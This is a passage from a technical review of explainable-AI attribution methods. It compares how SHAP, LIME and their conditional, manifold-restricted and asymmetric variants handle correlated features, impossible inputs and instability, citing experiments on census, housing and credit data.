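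They also computed SHAP scores on the Boston housing data, which has 506 records, 13 features and an average house value of about 22.5. The model was a linear regression with added terms for every pair of features, and it was the most accurate on test data of the three models they chose. For one house with a value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the property-tax feature got a score of 448. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so the other features' scores must have summed to roughly −465. Some of the filled-in inputs behind the 448 had predicted values near −1,000, which makes no sense as a house value.

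This is the (3, −2.5) pattern in a model that somebody might deploy, and the model's test accuracy would not have revealed it. It is an extreme case, because products of features can grow very large when the features take values that never occur together. Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect overall on the random forest and the neural network they trained on the same data, although one feature's importance in the network was still about 300% higher with unrestricted shuffling than with restricted shuffling.

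To isolate the effect, Lee and colleagues used a predictor that returns 1 for anyone over 50 and adds an extra amount, set by life stage, only when age and life stage contradict each other. For every real person, the output depends on age alone. As they increased the extra amount, Kernel SHAP gave life stage a larger score than age in a growing share of cases, while the share of impossible inputs stayed at 31.8%. They count this as an error, but it is correct under the marginal rule because the predictor does use life stage. The experiment doesn't establish which standard to use.

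Users' preferences don't settle the question either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant of the marginal rule that draws each missing feature separately, so the missing features no longer match even one another. The paper notes that this makes impossible inputs a bigger problem, yet the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest.

### Accurate models with different scores

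Real data rarely contain perfect copies of a feature, but a learning algorithm can still, to some extent, use one correlated feature in place of another. Several 2026 measurements show how much the scores vary as a result.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The paper compared 93,510 pairs of SHAP rankings, using only the test cases (about 68%) for which all five models predicted the same label. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

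In the census data, one of the 24 datasets, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases for 200 people who got the same prediction from a boosted-tree model and the logistic regression. The tree model's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex among the main features only for the logistic regression.

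Impossible inputs explain only part of these gaps, and how large a part is unknown. Two models can predict the same label for a real person with quite different probabilities, so their scores can differ even without impossible inputs. Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, and the two methods can fill in missing features by different rules.

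Scores can change even when the kind of model stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines what happens when a model is retrained with a different random seed. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use gets most of the credit. In the paper's idealized analysis, that feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 5. The observed imbalance is smaller, and in random forests it should fade as the number of trees grows.

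Because the seed decides which feature comes first, retraining can reverse the order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. A lender that reports the top feature as its reason for refusing a loan might give either one, depending on the seed. Each report could be accurate for its own model, just as (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are both accurate for the programs x1 and x2. But the applicant would be wrong to conclude that income ranked first because of the data rather than the seed.

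Instability varies considerably with the model and the data. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models with 47 features and measured the overlap between their lists of the five most important features, defined as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree ensembles and 0.38 for a neural network. The most important features differed substantially even between models with accuracies less than four percentage points apart.

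*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that equally good models had different top SHAP features in only 10–12% of comparisons on two simpler datasets. The paper suggests that simple data may contain little redundancy, so models would have fewer ways to reach the same predictions from different features.

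## Does LIME have the same problem?

LIME also runs the model on impossible inputs, because it invents each feature's value separately.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with the aim of local fidelity. No linear formula may describe a complicated model everywhere, but one might still describe how the model behaves near a single case. Their examples were mostly texts and images, where LIME alters a case by deleting words or greying out patches. The public LIME package also has a version for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out in detail. With continuous features and default settings, it works like this:

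1. Cut each feature into four bins that hold equal numbers of training cases.
2. Create a new point by picking a bin at random for each feature, then drawing a value inside that bin from a bell curve fitted to the training data. Repeat this 5,000 times.
3. Run the model on every new point.
4. Recode each value as 1 if it falls in the same bin as the case's own value, and as 0 if it doesn't.
5. Weight each point by exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the case, and ν is a setting called the kernel width.
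6. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from the 0s and 1s, and report its largest coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the formula short by first selecting a few features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

LIME assumes independence at step 2, where it picks a bin for years of employment without regard to the bin it picked for age. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even if two features are highly correlated in the training data, "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". If two continuous features are exact copies of each other, their bins will match in only a quarter of the points. LIME thus assumes more independence than the marginal rule, which takes all the missing values from one person's record, so those values are consistent with one another.

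*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) found a statistically significant difference between the points LIME generates and the training data. In some cases, the linear formula fit worse when the difference was larger. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes the same independent sampling for categorical features such as occupation. LIME draws each value at its overall frequency in the training data, regardless of the other features, so like SHAP it can produce a husband who has never married.

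### LIME on the two-copy data

The program x1 + 10·x1·(1 − x2) had marginal Shapley scores of 3 and −2.5 at (1, 1). LIME treats each yes/no value as its own bin. If the kernel is so wide that all four combinations get equal weight, the best linear formula is 2.5 + 6·x1 − 5·x2.

| Input | Can it occur? | Program's output | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 3.5 |
| (1, 0) | No | 11 | 8.5 |
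| (0, 1) | No | 0 | −2.5 |
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 2.5 |

The x1 coefficient of 6 is the average output when x1 is 1 (the mean of 1 and 11) minus the average when x1 is 0. Likewise, the x2 coefficient is 0.5 − 5.5 = −5. Both are twice the marginal Shapley scores, because LIME compares a value of 1 with a value of 0, whereas SHAP compares it with the population average, which is halfway between. If the program returned 1 instead of 11 at (1, 0), it would always return x1, and the coefficients would be 1 and 0. The size and sign of these scores therefore come from the output at (1, 0), an input that nobody can have.

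Weighting points by closeness makes the problem worse here. LIME measures distance by counting the features that differ. The impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each differ from (1, 1) in one feature, while the only other real input, (0, 0), differs in both. At the default width for two features (ν² = 1.5), each impossible input therefore gets a weight of 0.72, while (0, 0) gets 0.51. The coefficients become 5.2 and −5.8, and they approach 1 and −10 as the kernel narrows further.

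### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

Lundberg and Lee built KernelSHAP by keeping LIME's regression and changing the weights. Each row of the regression is now a coalition, with a 1 for every feature that keeps its actual value, and the quantity to predict is v(S). A coalition of s features out of n gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. They proved that with these weights, squared error and no penalty on the coefficients, the regression returns the Shapley values. With four features, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for coalitions of one, two and three features. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more features change.

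The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the regression must match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. In the example above, v(1) = 6 and v(2) = 0.5 get equal weight, and the two coefficients must sum to 0.5, the difference between the prediction and the average. The best-fitting coefficients are then 3 and −2.5.

LIME has no such constraint, and its formula gives 3.5 for a case where the program returns 1. A reader therefore can't take a LIME coefficient as a share of the prediction. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the mismatch is unavoidable with bins, because every case in the same set of bins gets the same formula even if the model gives those cases different predictions. They also prove that LIME keeps some of the Shapley properties. The coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of the coefficients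 for each, and a feature the model never uses gets zero, apart from sampling noise.

Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict high income, then coarsely rounded people's ages before giving them to the unchanged model. Across 120 people, the change in SHAP's score for age had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in the predicted probability, depending on the rounding. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10. Patel suggests this is because SHAP has to divide any change in the prediction among the features, while LIME lacks this constraint, so the constant in its formula can absorb the change. The experiment couldn't rule out other reasons.

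### What the coefficients estimate

Garreau and von Luxburg derived what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of points grows. With p bins per feature and a wide kernel, the coefficient of feature j is

β(j) = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | j in the case's bin] − E[f] )

where the averages run over LIME's generated points. A little algebra turns this into something simpler: the average output when feature j is in the case's bin, minus the average output when it is in any other bin.

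This is a causal effect on the program's output, because LIME picks each feature's bin at random and independently of the other features. The defence that the marginal rule intervenes on the model therefore applies to LIME too, as long as the question is about the model.

But it is an average effect, and the kernel width determines what LIME averages over. In the example, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x2 is 1 and by 11 when x2 is 0. Equal weights give the average, 6. A very narrow kernel gives 1, the effect of that edit for someone with x2 = 1. For x2, the narrow kernel gives −10, which is also correct for this case, but the edit it measures produces an impossible input.

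Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object to this averaging even when the features are independent and every input is possible. They consider a program that uses x1 and x2 when x6 is negative, and x3 and x4 when x6 is positive. For a case with a negative x6, changing x3 alone does nothing, yet both LIME and SHAP can give x3 a nonzero score because they also run the program on points where x6 is positive. Amoukou and Brunel count this as an error and propose grouping cases in which the features matter in similar ways, then scoring the features within each group. Someone who wants to know which features could affect the output if several changed at once might prefer that x3 get a score.

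With the default bins, a LIME coefficient compares one range of values with all the others, so it isn't a local slope, though people often describe it as one. Patel switched the binning off, and the coefficients then were slopes. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's partial derivatives, which are its true slopes. A linear model's slope gives the effect of an edit of any size.

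For other models, a slope can poorly predict what a particular edit would do. In Patel's experiment, the linear formula accounted for a median of about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's outputs (an R² of 0.545), and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. Karimi (2026) notes in *Position* that some researchers nevertheless read such scores as estimates of individual causal effects.

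### Bins, width and chance

LIME's settings can change its scores a good deal. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, when a linear model gives a feature the coefficient λ, the feature's LIME score is λ times the gap between the mean of the case's bin and the average of the other bins' means. If the feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the case has a value of 1, then with four bins, the case's bin has a mean of 2.5, the other three average about −0.8, and the score is about 3.3·λ. With five bins, the case falls in the middle bin, which has a mean of 0, and the other four also average 0, so the score is zero however large λ is. In their simulation with ten such features, going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

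The zero is correct for the comparison LIME makes, because the effects of moving the feature up and down cancel. As with a marginal Shapley score of zero, it doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. The kernel width can also reverse a coefficient's sign. In a model of wine quality, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose coefficient was negative at some widths and positive at others. This can happen when a feature raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others, because the width changes how much each combination counts.

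LIME's explanations also depend on chance. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that the most frequent criticism of LIME is its instability: two runs on the same case give different results. Patel measured this with 5,000 generated points per run. Between two runs, the median change in age's share of the total score was 0.0044 for LIME and 0.0009 for KernelSHAP. The average user might not notice, since in the median comparison two LIME runs shared all of their top three features. The comparison also favours KernelSHAP because it evaluated 60,000 inputs per explanation (1,500 coalitions on 40 background records each).

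Drawing more points reduces this kind of instability in LIME, but not the effect of impossible inputs. In the example above, a million points would only bring the coefficients closer to 6 and −5.

### Drawing neighbours that could exist

Several researchers have therefore changed how LIME draws its points. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) trains a generative network to imitate the data, draws the new points from that network, and discards those that its detector classifies as unrealistic.

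*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) introduces CALIME, which uses a causal graph to create neighbours instead. In the paper's motivating example, a bank refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. LIME attributes the refusal to the education level, partly because it uses invented customers who are 24 and have a PhD. CALIME first learns a causal graph from the data with a causal discovery algorithm. It then fits a distribution to each feature that has no causes in the graph, and a regression that predicts every other feature from its causes. To create a neighbour, it changes some of the features without causes and recalculates the features that depend on them. If the graph has an arrow from age to education, education can change only when age does. The remaining steps are the same as in LIME.

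In tests with random forests and neural networks on five public datasets, CALIME's neighbours were more realistic than LIME's, and its formula usually fitted better. The results below are for the four datasets on which Cinquini and Guidotti also compared CALIME with other variants. The distance is the average distance from a generated point to the nearest real record.

| Dataset | R², LIME | R², CALIME | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME |
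|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.188 | 0.085 |
| Red wine | 0.489 | 0.683 | 0.234 | 0.092 |
| Image segments | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.608 | 0.487 |
| Breast-cancer cells | 0.650 | 0.726 | 0.340 | 0.298 |

LIME did slightly better than CALIME for a neural network on the breast-cancer data when the formula used all 30 features (0.44 against 0.41), and its explanations were at least as stable with four features or fewer. CALIME also takes about ten times as long and works only with continuous features. It is unclear how much the causal graph contributes, because the generative-network method, which has no graph, beat CALIME on two other measures of realism on three of the four datasets.

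The improvement in R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cinquini and Guidotti computed R² for each method on that method's own generated points. In the two-copy data, LIME's formula has an R² of 0.71 across all four combinations. A method that drew only (0, 0) and (1, 1) would reach 1, because its sample would leave out the input that a linear formula can't fit.

It also could no longer tell the features apart. If x1 and x2 always change together, any two coefficients that sum to 1 fit equally well, so the programs x1 and x2 would get the same explanation, as they do under the conditional rule. Even with the right graph, the coefficients would not be the effects of setting x1 or x2 in the world. If x1 causes x2, setting x1 to 1 instead of 0 raises the output of either program by 1, but a regression that splits the credit equally between the features gives x1 only 0.5. CALIME uses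 the graph to decide which points to draw, and none of its tests compared the scores with known causal effects.

Recent work on LIME has mostly pursued other goals. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, sorts the problems that researchers have tackled into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. *ABLE* (2025) lists stability and fidelity as the two critical properties of a useful local explanation, though a method can have both and still rely on data describing people who couldn't exist.

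*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replace the linear formula with a more flexible one. This helps when the model is curved or stepped near the case, but the formula is still fitted to impossible inputs. On the two-copy data, a formula with an added x1·x2 term would reproduce all four outputs exactly, including the 11. *ITL-LIME* (2025), which borrows real cases from a related dataset when data are scarce, included a more demanding check that compared the local formulas' predictions with the true labels of real test cases. Its predictions matched the labels more closely than standard LIME's did.

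## Does filling in realistic values solve the problem?

If software could apply the conditional rule exactly, the model would never run on an impossible input. But matching cases to the person on the known features is hard to do well. The scores also change when the analyst lists a feature twice, and the analyst can't use them to tell a cause from an effect.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for the rule because v(S) should resemble the prediction when we know only the features in S. The conditional expectation estimates that prediction with the smallest average squared error. Kernel SHAP's estimate is poor when features are correlated, since it gives a 19-year-old the average applicant's work history.

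In a 2019 simulation with a linear model and three equally correlated features, Aas and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all their own methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. However, they measured accuracy against the exact conditional scores. Janzing and colleagues measured it against the marginal scores and reached the opposite conclusion, so we can't use either experiment to choose between the rules.

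Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, ran a test whose right answer doesn't depend on either formula. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden variable, which was either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every case correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to those five features. Under the marginal rule, a quarter of the explanations failed with minimal noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional rule failed far less often. The marginal rule fills in features from a random record, which mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and creates new outliers.

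### Proxies and redlining

The conditional rule can also reveal that a model relies on a proxy. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders excluded race from their decisions but used zip codes, which are strongly linked to race in a segregated city. An auditor who randomizes only the race entry finds no influence. Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditional rule can detect this influence, because race helps predict zip code.

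Frye and colleagues showed the difference in 2020 with a neural network that predicted income from census data. They trained it further, penalizing it for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

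A conditional score for race is still weak evidence of discrimination. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the scores for a linear model f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where both features have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ:

φ(1) = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

Suppose the model returns x2 and ignores x1, the correlation is 0.5, and the person has x1 = 2 and x2 = 0. The output is 0, which is average. Yet x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores −0.5, because a high x1 raises the expected value of x2, and learning that x2 is only average cancels that increase. These scores correctly describe the information each feature gives about the output. But if x1 is race, it would get the same score whether x2 was a proxy for race or a legitimate measure of ability to repay that happened to correlate with race. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis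 can also identify proxies.

### Estimating the missing values

The software needs six conditional distributions to apply the conditional rule to a model whose features are age, income and years of employment. Examples are the distribution of income and years of employment given age, and the distribution of years of employment given age and income. A model with d features requires 2^d − 2 distributions, one for each coalition of features except the empty and full ones, so a model with 20 features requires 1,048,574.

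The obvious approach is to look up people in the data who match exactly, but it breaks down when features take many values. If nobody else shares the applicant's exact income, or their exact value on any other feature, every non-empty coalition matches only the applicant. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, and all the features end up with equal scores, whatever the model does. The main alternatives are:

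- Gaussian: assume that the features follow a joint bell curve. One set of averages, variances and correlations then determines the distribution for every coalition. The missing features have the conditional mean μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S), where μ stands for averages and Σ for covariances.
- Gaussian copula: convert each feature to a bell-curve scale according to its rank, apply the Gaussian method, and convert the results back.
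- Nearest cases: weight the training cases by how closely they match the person on the features in S, and average the model's outputs using the missing values from those cases.
- Neural networks: train one network to fill in any set of missing features, or to predict the model's output directly from any set of known ones.

The Gaussian method can create impossible inputs. Suppose the average applicant is 40 and has worked for 18 years, and each extra year of age goes with 0.8 more years of work. For a 19-year-old, the method draws values for years of work around 18 − 0.8·21 = 1.2, and many of them will be negative. The copula avoids negative values by returning only values within the range of the data, though a combination of them may still be impossible.

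The nearest-case method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but close matches become scarce as the coalition grows. Aas and colleagues found that it worked very well for small coalitions but worse than the Gaussian and copula methods for larger ones, so they also tested using it for coalitions of up to three features and another method above that. The nearest-case method's results depend on how fast the weights fall with distance. If they hardly fall at all, every case counts almost equally, and the method is almost the same as the marginal rule.

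A network that predicts the model's output from partial inputs is fast to use, but Yeh, Lee and colleagues argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) that it is even harder to train than the original model. They also prove that the network that best fits a finite training set gives the same results as exact matching on that set, including the equal scores.

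*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the need for this modelling as a disadvantage of the conditional rule. Software has since made this modelling easier. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, an R package with a Python version, which offers all of these methods and several others. One of the additional methods groups similar training cases with a decision tree and requires 2^d − 2 trees, whereas a single neural network can cover all the coalitions. The package also saves time by sampling coalitions until the scores are stable.

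Users can compare the methods on their own data by measuring how far each method's v(S) is from the actual predictions, averaged over people and coalitions. In a 2020 test by Frye and colleagues on ten yes/no questions about drug use, the mean squared error was 0.0634 with marginal filling, 0.0536 with a network that filled in features, and 0.0441 with a network that predicted outputs. Exact matching, feasible because there were so few possible answers, gave 0.0436, the lowest achievable value. Users usually don't know that lowest value, so they can rank the methods but can't tell how good the best one is. Jullum and colleagues also note that errors in v(S) for different coalitions may cancel out in the scores.

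They report that almost all other packages compute only marginal scores. SHAP's TreeExplainer has a path-based setting meant to follow the conditional rule, but they describe its results as often severely biased. Frye and colleagues found that this setting's scores on the drug data roughly followed the marginal scores.

### Adding a copy of a feature

Kumar and colleagues raise an objection, based on redundant features, that better estimates don't resolve. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and v is measured from the average prediction, so v(empty) = 0. Let v(A) = 6, v(B) = 2 and v(A,B) = 12. Feature A adds 6 if it joins first and 10 if it joins after B, so it scores the average, 8. Feature B adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins after A, so it scores 4.

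Now add a feature C that always equals B. Under the conditional rule, knowing C is the same as knowing B, and knowing both is no better than knowing one. So v(C) = v(B,C) = 2 and v(A,C) = v(A,B,C) = 12. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 2 |
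| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 8.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

A's score has risen from 8 to 8.67 because A now joins first in only a third of the orders instead of half. In general, for a model with these three features,

φ(A) = (1/3)·v(A) + (2/3)·[v(A,B) − v(B)]

φ(B) = φ(C) = (1/3)·v(B) + (1/6)·[v(A,B) − v(A)]

This can happen even when the predictions stay the same. A program that reads A, B and C gives every real person the same output as a program that reads only A and B and uses B in place of C. Frye and colleagues consider it a strength that the conditional rule gives such programs the same explanation, but it does so only if the analyst lists the same features for both.

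Kumar and colleagues imagine that B is a sensitive feature and C a non-sensitive one that matches it perfectly. Two fairness audits of the same model could then give B different scores: 4 if C isn't listed as a feature, and 1.67 if it is. More copies would lower the score further. With nine identical features in place of B, A would score 9.6 and each of the nine only 0.27. Under the marginal rule, by contrast, listing a feature that the program doesn't read doesn't change the other scores.

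Features that partly duplicate others cause a milder version of the problem. When Chen and colleagues included body mass index in the explanation of a mortality model that didn't use it, the importance of the other features fell.

Adding the scores of related features afterwards doesn't restore the original result, since B and C together now score 3.33 instead of 4. Treating them as a single player from the start restores it, but then somebody has to decide which features belong together, which is much less obvious at a correlation of 0.7 than at 1. Another remedy is to restrict the order in which features join, but this requires knowing which of them causes the other.

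### Why matching is not intervening

Finding people who match on A shows what B tends to be when A has a given value, but not why. *Causal Shapley Values* confirms this for linear models, where the conditional scores are the same whether one feature causes the other or both share a common cause.

The lender's program reads only the licence, but the conditional rule gives the course and the licence equal scores. Those scores make some sense as advice if the course leads to the licence. If the course were instead a refresher open only to licence holders, and all of them took it, the records and scores would be the same, but taking the course would not change the prediction. Matching on a collider can also add misleading links.

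Rozenfeld shows that the conditional rule implicitly averages over two causal orders. Suppose A causes B, and we credit the cause first. With the numbers above, A gets v(A) = 6 and B gets the remaining 6. If B causes A, B gets 2 and A gets 10. The averages are 8 for A and 4 for B, which are exactly the conditional scores. The two orders can't both be real, and the conditional scores, read causally, are wrong under each. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation and that analysts should prefer the marginal rule, whose problems with impossible inputs are only practical.

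The criticism applies to anyone who reads conditional scores as effects, but not to someone who uses them only to describe information, since using the 8 and 4 that way involves no causal claim. Calling the marginal rule's problems practical also seems too generous. In the two-copy case, no amount of extra data would determine what a model returns for (1, 0), and the marginal scores depend on that output.

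### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that each rule suits a different purpose. Their example of being "true to the model" is a loan experiment, in which marginal scores did better at finding the features that would lower an applicant's predicted risk. For being "true to the data", they used an example from biology, where researchers care less about a particular model than about which genes affect the response to a drug.

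In one experiment, researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the others. A gene with no weight gets a marginal score of zero even if it is one of the 40. The conditional rule spreads the credit across the group, and at every cutoff its top-ranked genes included more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

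Here the benchmark is causal, but the simulation made the task easier than it would be in a laboratory. Genes could affect the response but not the reverse, and no hidden cause affected both. With real patients, a gene that merely reacts to the disease could also rank highly.

The conditional rule was also unnecessary for this purpose. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, and explained it with the marginal rule, which worked about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional distributions had taken six hours on a laptop.

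*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) agrees that the choice depends on the purpose, and recommends marginal scores in court and conditional ones in a hospital. But it rejects the slogan, because conditional scores depend on the model as well as the data. It splits each conditional score into a direct part, which comes from intervening on the feature, and an indirect part, which comes through dependent features. For the program x2 on the two-copy data, the marginal scores at (1, 1) are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, and the conditional scores are 0.25 each. The indirect parts are therefore 0.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2. Reporting both parts at least shows how much of a score comes from correlation.

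### Limiting the intervention to realistic inputs

Other researchers keep the random replacement and try to stop impossible inputs from affecting the result. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which discards every filled-in input outside a region Z of realistic cases:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

Suppose the region allows a 19-year-old up to three years of work experience. The conditional rule draws 0, 1, 2 or 3 years as often as each occurs among 19-year-olds. ManifoldShap uses age only to rule out values above three, and draws the remaining values in proportion to how often each occurs in the whole population. A classifier trained to recognize unrealistic cases can define the region. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no rule that averages the model's outputs and ignores those outside the region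 stays closer to the original intervention than ManifoldShap.

Researchers tested ManifoldShap in 2023 on a model that returned x1 and ignored x2, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. Over 500 cases, x2 scored higher than x1 in none of them under the marginal rule, 4% under ManifoldShap and more than 30% under the conditional rule. The researchers then made the model depend strongly on x2 outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. After that change, x2 scored higher in more than half of the cases under the marginal rule, but in only about 10% under ManifoldShap.

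Another test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and a classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on two meaningless columns for all others. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a meaningless column first. However, the classifier and ManifoldShap used the same boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs. A developer trying to hide discrimination would be unlikely to tell an auditor where that boundary was.

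ManifoldShap gives up the general guarantee that an unused feature scores zero. Taufiq and colleagues can prove it only for regions that limit each feature separately, which can't exclude an unrealistic combination of individually acceptable values. For example, if the region in the two-copy data contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), setting x1 to 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only permitted input, just as the conditional rule does. The programs x1 and x2 then get identical scores again. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses causal accuracy when realistic cases fill only a thin part of the space, which is also where the marginal rule produces the most impossible inputs.

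Yeh and colleagues instead multiply each output by the probability of its input. Their joint-baseline value function compares the case x with a single reference case x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest)

An impossible input has a probability of zero, so its output no longer counts, however extreme it is. With continuous features, p is a density. Yeh and colleagues prove that this value function is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms, one of which limits how much changes in the model's output at improbable inputs can affect it. It also takes less computation than the conditional rule, because it requires estimating only how probable each filled-in input is. On a set of photographs, training the classifier that estimates this probability took 74 seconds, against 2,976 seconds for a network that estimated conditional values.

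In 2022, they trained an income model that favoured one sex, then altered it on unrealistic inputs while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test cases. The score for sex barely changed under their method, but it dropped sharply under the marginal rule and by more than half under two estimates of the conditional rule. Conditional scores are supposed to depend only on real cases, but the estimates are imperfect, and even the exact rule can give great weight to rare cases. If a coalition includes an unusual value, the few people who share it determine v(S).

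The drawback of the joint-baseline method is that its scores describe f multiplied by p instead of f alone. Suppose 80% of a population has the features (1, 1), 20% has (0, 0), and a program returns 1 for everyone. To explain the output for (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference, the method uses v(empty) = 0.2, v(1) = v(2) = 0 and v(1,2) = 0.8. Both features score 0.3 because (1, 1) is more common than (0, 0), even though the program doesn't use either feature. Taufiq and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. For two independent features with standard bell-curve distributions, the model exp(x1²/2) depends only on x1, but multiplying it by the density cancels x1. The method then gives x1 a score of zero for every person.

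## Do Shapley values become causal when causes are added before effects?

The conditional rule splits credit between a cause and its effect because the Shapley formula averages over every order in which features can join, including orders that put the effect first. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye et al., 2019) keeps the conditional rule but restricts the orders. If age affects education, for instance, the average can include only orders in which age joins before education.

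The lender's program reads only the licence and ignores the training course. For an applicant with both, whichever feature is added first raises v from 1/2 to 1 and gets all the credit.

| Orders allowed | Score of the course | Score of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Course first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Licence first | 0 | 0.5 |

The second row is correct as a causal claim if the course leads to the licence, because sending everyone on the course would then raise the average prediction by 0.5. The third row is correct if the course is only a refresher for licence holders. The user can't tell from the records which is true, so they have to supply the order themselves.

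### Dropping the symmetry axiom

The symmetry axiom rules out the second and third rows, because two features that always match add the same amount to every coalition. Frye and colleagues consider this too restrictive when one of the features is known to determine the other, since a user may then want to give all the credit to the cause. They drop symmetry, keep the other three axioms, and define the score of feature i as

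φ(i) = Σ w(π) · [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ]

The sum runs over all orders π of the features, and the weights w(π) are nonnegative and add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley values. Whatever the weights, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, because the contributions in each order do.

The remaining axioms don't determine the weights, and Frye and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. The distal choice allows only orders in which known causes are added before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. The proximate choice puts effects first, so a root cause gets credit only for what its effects don't already reveal.

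Neither choice needs a complete causal graph. A user who knows only that age comes before everything else can put age first and average over all orders of the other features. Someone who knows the full sequence may use just one order, while a user with no knowledge of the causal order gets the ordinary scores. This helps in practice because a dataset can have hundreds of features, and hardly anyone knows how all of them are related.

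The method needs the conditional rule, or something like it. Under the marginal rule, each feature in a linear model adds the same amount in every order, so restricting the orders would not change the Shapley values.

### Census records, college admissions and brain signals

Frye and colleagues first tried the distal choice on their census model of income, which was right for 84.7% of the test cases. They put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, which include education, occupation and marital status. Only one in 495 of the possible feature orders fits this rule.

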